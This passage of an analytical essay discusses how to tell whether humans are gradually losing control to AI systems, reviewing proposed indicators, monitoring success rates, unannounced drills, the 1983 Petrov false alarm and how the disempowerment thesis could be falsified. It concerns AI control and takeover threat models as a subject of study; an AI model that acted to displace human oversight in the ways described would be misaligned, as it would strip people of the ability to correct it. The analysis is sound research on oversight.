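People who have failed to regain control for ten years may still regain it later. Robodebt had survived almost two years of public criticism by late 2018, and it ended the next year. To show that a loss of control is permanent, somebody has to explain what closed off each realistic way of regaining it.

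This standard is much stricter than the one for everyday decisions. By the everyday standard, a family that loses its flat because an appeal was slow has lost control, even if the government abolishes the system a month later. Such losses are real, but many of them together do not amount to a permanent loss of control.

Nobody can directly observe whether a loss of control is permanent, so Sienicki and Sienicki suggest measuring the steps before it, such as how often people detect dangerous behaviour in time and how often they then stop it. Suppose an agency notices 60% of faulty model updates early enough to act and fixes half of those, so it prevents harm from 30% of all faulty updates. If better monitoring let it notice 90%, it would still prevent harm from only 45%, so it might do better to improve its repairs. Their paper is a conceptual analysis with no estimates of its own, and success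 rates from local incidents can't simply be applied to a whole civilisation.

### Indicators for a whole society

Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for each of the institutions they think people could lose influence over:

- *Economy:* AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital; the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make; and how much AI systems spend without supervision.
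- *Culture:* how much widely consumed content people create themselves, and how common and how deep relationships between people and AI are.
- *Politics:* how complex laws have become, as a rough guide to whether people can understand them; the role of AI in courts, policy and security; and how well democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes.

They would also track how changes in one area affect another, for example by measuring the use of AI in lobbying.

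Most of these indicators measure how much AI people use, so they have the weakness the LessWrong post describes. AI could make most of a company's major decisions while its directors regularly reject the bad ones. Laws can also become more complex without AI. The most useful indicator is whether democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes, because it is about control. It is also the hardest to measure, and Kulveit and colleagues don't explain how.

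They acknowledge much of this. They list as an open question how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence, and they admit that for many of these systems we have no outside reference point. An auditor can check a benefit payment against the law, but there is no similar standard for how much influence people ought to have over their culture.

Moon and Boudreaux suggest tracking who belongs to "decisive coalitions" (groups whose agreement is enough to settle a matter) and how many members are human. This would reveal whether a government had quietly removed people from its decisions. But it would miss the difference between the north and south offices, because a human approves every case in both.

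Indicators of AI use would be more informative alongside the tests. If AI's share of corporate decisions doubled and companies could still reverse those decisions as quickly as before, they would have delegated more without losing control. If reversals took longer every year, the same doubling would be worrying.

### Control that nobody has tried to use

A more serious difficulty is that control can look intact until somebody tries to use it. If politicians came to rely on AI for their laws, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, parliament would still look much as it does today.

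In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) worry that human control in armed forces could decline so subtly that nobody notices until commanders have already given up their authority. They call for a formal definition of disempowerment and studies that track it over time.

Human control worked in September 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer responsible for alerting his superiors, departed from procedure and declared a false alarm. He was right: the satellites had been reacting to sunlight on clouds. The accidental error tested human control much as a deliberately planted one would. It shows that one officer could overrule the system that night, but not how many others would have done the same.

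The tests let an agency practise using control before an emergency, but a drill provides evidence only about disturbances of roughly the same kind and size. An agency that manages ten days without its model may not manage a year. Staff who know the date will prepare, and an agency could keep a special team for drills while everyone else forgot how to do the work. Unannounced tests with randomly chosen staff would help.

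A drill cannot show whether a minister would accept the political consequences of switching a system off permanently. The best evidence on that is how governments have acted in real disputes, which are rare and differ from one another. Drills are still useful, because an agency that has tried to work without its model for ten days knows more about how it would manage than one that has never tried.

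### A thesis that nothing could refute

The claim that AI systems are taking control can't be tested if both protest and the absence of protest count as evidence for it. When people protest against an AI system, someone who believes the claim can say that the protesters feel they are losing power. When nobody protests, the same person can say that the systems have already shaped what people want.

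Sceptics can make the same mistake. If a government withdraws a system, they can say people are in control, and if it keeps a harmful one for years, they can say people chose to keep it. Both sides should say beforehand what would change their minds.

It is possible to tell influence from loss of control in the case of narrow AI systems. If these systems are gradually taking control from organisations, the organisations that rely on them more should, over the years, catch fewer planted errors, respond more slowly to new goals and need longer to work without them. Similar organisations that rely on them less should not show the same decline. If ten years of records from benefits agencies showed no such difference, the thesis would be wrong about benefits agencies. If the records showed a large and growing difference, sceptics would have to explain it.

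Predictions about a whole society are harder to derive, partly because the theories are vague. Jedlička argues that many of the gaps in accounts of gradual disempowerment arise because the accounts don't spell out the social processes they invoke. Kulveit and colleagues do make some checkable claims, such as that governments become less responsive to citizens as they depend less on citizens' taxes. To turn this claim into a test, they would need to say how much responsiveness would fall, how soon, and what result would count against the claim.

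It may be reasonable to say that results from today's systems can't refute a thesis about future AI. But anyone who dismisses today's successful corrections because future systems will be different can't use today's failures as evidence either.

When people don't object to a decision, it may be because they are content with it, don't know about it, or can't afford to fight it. An agency that stops people's payments could find out which by offering a random half of them a free human review, with a clear explanation and an answer within a week. If many of them accept and win, while hardly anyone in the other half appeals, then the earlier silence didn't mean that people agreed. If few accept even though they understand the offer, it is more likely that most people had no objection.
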